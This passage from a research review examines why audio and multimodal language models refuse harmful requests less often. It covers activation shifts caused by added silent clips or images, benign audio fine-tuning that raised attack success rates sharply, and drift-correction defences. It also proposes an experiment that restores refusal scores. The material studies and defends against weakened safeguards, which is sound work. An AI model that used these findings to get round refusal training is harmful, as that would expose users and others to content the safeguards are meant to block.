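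Splitting a request gives the model more than one kind of input and forces it to combine them before it can recognise the harm. Adding a silent clip to a typed request gives the model a second kind of input, but it doesn't have to combine the two because the text contains the whole request. Adding a silent clip or a blank image to the complete typed requests in this test would therefore show how much of the drop comes only from having more than one kind of input.

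A change can also weaken refusal without pointing along the refusal direction. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, compared typed requests with versions of the same requests that used several kinds of input. They took the average difference in hidden states and removed the part along the refusal direction. They then subtracted the remainder, g, from the states of multimodal prompts:

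$$h' = h - \lambda g$$

This doesn't change the refusal score at that layer, because g is at right angles to the refusal direction. The attack success rate still generally fell as λ increased, and refusal scores rose in later layers. Later layers use the whole hidden state, so the change can still affect the score there. A large λ also damaged the models' general abilities.

This complicates the first section's example of an activation shift, in which one clip moved a question's activation from (5, 4) to (9, 1) and left its refusal score at 6.2. The shift could still lower the score several layers later, so an unchanged score at one layer wouldn't show that the clip has no effect on refusal.

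Guo and colleagues also built a version that adjusts the strength of the correction for each prompt. It lowered the attack success rate for combined audio and text from 48.8% to 25.8% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and from 35.2% to 16.6% in MiniCPM-o 4.5. ShiftDC, which corrects only along the safety direction, lowered the rate to 27.2% in the first model but only to 35.0% in the second. On audio alone, ShiftDC did better than the adjustable version in both models. The best correction may differ between models and kinds of input. The added inputs in these prompts carried harmful content, so the difference g may partly reflect how well the model understood them, a complication that silent audio would avoid.

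### Harmless audio training that weakened refusal

A model can also refuse less often when its weights change and the input stays the same. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three models on harmless spoken questions, such as when scientists developed the polio vaccine. They froze the audio encoders and trained small sets of added weights in the language models. They then tested the models on 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech.

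For some runs, they chose the quarter of the questions whose transcripts were closest in meaning to harmful requests. As controls, they trained on a random quarter, and on text transcripts of the closest quarter instead of the recordings. The table gives the attack success rate after each kind of training:

| Training data | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.62% | 7.69% | 0.19% |
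| Random quarter, as audio | 5.38% | 13.85% | 5.19% |
| Quarter closest in meaning, as audio | 87.12% | 20.19% | 9.42% |
| The same closest quarter, as text | – | 2.12% | 16.35% |

Kimi-Audio's 87.12% is unusually high. Training it on the closest half of the data gave 27.50%, and training it on a random three-quarters gave 32.69%. Adding café noise to the recordings in the closest quarter lowered the rate to 0.96%. The effect evidently depends heavily on the details of training. The choice of data mattered less in the other two models.

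As a control, Roh and colleagues trained the models on text instead of audio. Training on text made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than it had been originally, while training on audio made it less safe. In Qwen2.5-Omni, text reduced safety more than audio did. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how each one's connector transforms sound. They could not run the control on Kimi-Audio because its training software requires audio, so there is no text result to compare with its very high rate.

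They also measured hidden states along a refusal direction in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average score fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the closest quarter as audio, but stayed near 186 after training on text. In Qwen2.5-Omni it fell from about 310 to 37 with audio and 42 with text. The Qwen2.5-Omni figures are less reliable because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests. Its refusal direction is the difference between the 519 refusals and that one answer, so it may partly reflect that request's subject.

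Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harmful content but stopped refusing it. Their evidence for detection is indirect. The frozen encoders produced the same vectors as before, and the models' scores on reasoning tests changed little, but the backbone interprets those vectors, and its weights had changed. A safety instruction also brought attack success on these requests close to zero in all three models, which suggests that they could still recognise harm. But the researchers report the instruction's effect only on harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would give the same result.

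Training on speech can also weaken refusal of typed requests. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on 1,400 spoken questions with safe answers, its rate of harmful responses to typed questions rose from 10.93% to 36.11%. The same training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate from 13.09% to 24.0%. Their method, which pushes the models towards refusing harmful spoken questions, lowered the typed rates to 2.80% and 2.69%, respectively. The encoders were frozen throughout, so both kinds of training acted on the language model. These results support multimodal training as one possible cause of the gap between audio models and their backbones on text-only requests.

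Weakened refusal and a shift caused by a clip are therefore separate possible causes, though they may combine. Suppose a model refuses when its margin is above zero, training lowers the margin by 3, and a silent clip lowers it by 1.5:

| | No clip | Silent clip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original weights | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| After further training on harmless audio | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The clip shifts the margin by the same amount in both rows, but only the retrained model stops refusing. Researchers could test this by measuring the effect of silence before and after the kind of training that Roh and colleagues used. If silence shifted the margin equally in both versions but changed the answers only after training, weak refusal would explain why some models are vulnerable to a small shift. If silence shifted the margin more after training, the training would also have made the model more sensitive to the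 clip.

### Restoring the refusal score under a silent clip

The missing experiment would combine Foo and Lee's method with the design of the Monash test. Researchers would measure the refusal score of a typed request with and without a silent clip. They would then keep the clip attached, reset the score to its value without the clip, and see whether the model refuses again.

Researchers would first fit the direction on separate typed prompts, with harmful and harmless requests in the same natural style. They would also check that removing the direction changes the model's written answers when there is no audio clip. If the answers stay the same, as they did in DeSTA2.5-Audio, restoring the score would be weak evidence about refusal.

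For each test request, they would record the hidden state at the last position of the prompt in each layer. Let s₀ be the score along the unit-length direction r̂ without a clip, and s₁ the score with silence. The restored state is

$$h_{\text{restored}} = h_{\text{clip}} + (s_0 - s_1)\,\hat r$$

In the two-dimensional example, silence moved a harmful question to (2, 3), which lowered its score from 6.2 to 3.6. Adding 2.6 times (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.56, 5.08), which restores the score to 6.2. As with ShiftDC, this leaves the rest of the shift unchanged.

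The share of the lost margin that returns would be

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{clip}}}{G_{\text{no clip}} - G_{\text{clip}}}$$

If silence lowered the average margin from 3 to −1 and the correction raised it to 2.5, the correction would have recovered 3.5 of the 4 lost points, or 87.5%. Researchers should calculate recovery from averages over many requests, because the ratio is unstable when a clip hardly changes the margin. They should also score the model's full written answers, not just the margin.

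The correction may need to cover several layers. The last position still takes in information from the audio positions after layer 16, so a score restored at layer 16 could fall again by layer 20. Guo and colleagues' results are another reason to track the score through the whole backbone, since a change at right angles to the direction may affect the score only in later layers.

The possible results would point to different explanations:

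| Effect of silence on the score | Effect of restoring the score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls for most requests | Refusals return | Silence weakens refusal along this direction |
| Falls for most requests | Refusals don't return | Silence also disrupts refusal in some other way |
| Hardly changes in any layer | Little to restore | The change in answers depends on something outside this direction |
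| Rises for some requests and falls for others | Answers follow the score | Silence makes refusal less stable without favouring compliance |

As with images, even if the correction brought refusals back, that would not prove that the fall in score was enough to cause their loss. Researchers could test this by lowering the score of the same request without a clip by s₀ − s₁. If the model then answered, the shift along this direction would be enough by itself. An equally large change along a random direction should neither restore refusals nor remove them. Researchers could also use harmless borderline requests to check whether the correction restores the model's original decisions or makes it refuse more of everything.

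Qwen2-Audio is a good first choice for this test because silence changed its rate of harmful answers in the Monash experiment and its refusals usually begin with recognisable words. Qwen2.5-Omni has the better-studied refusal direction, but it refused every harmful request in Foo and Lee's baseline test. Researchers would first need to find typed requests that it refuses on their own but answers when silence is attached.
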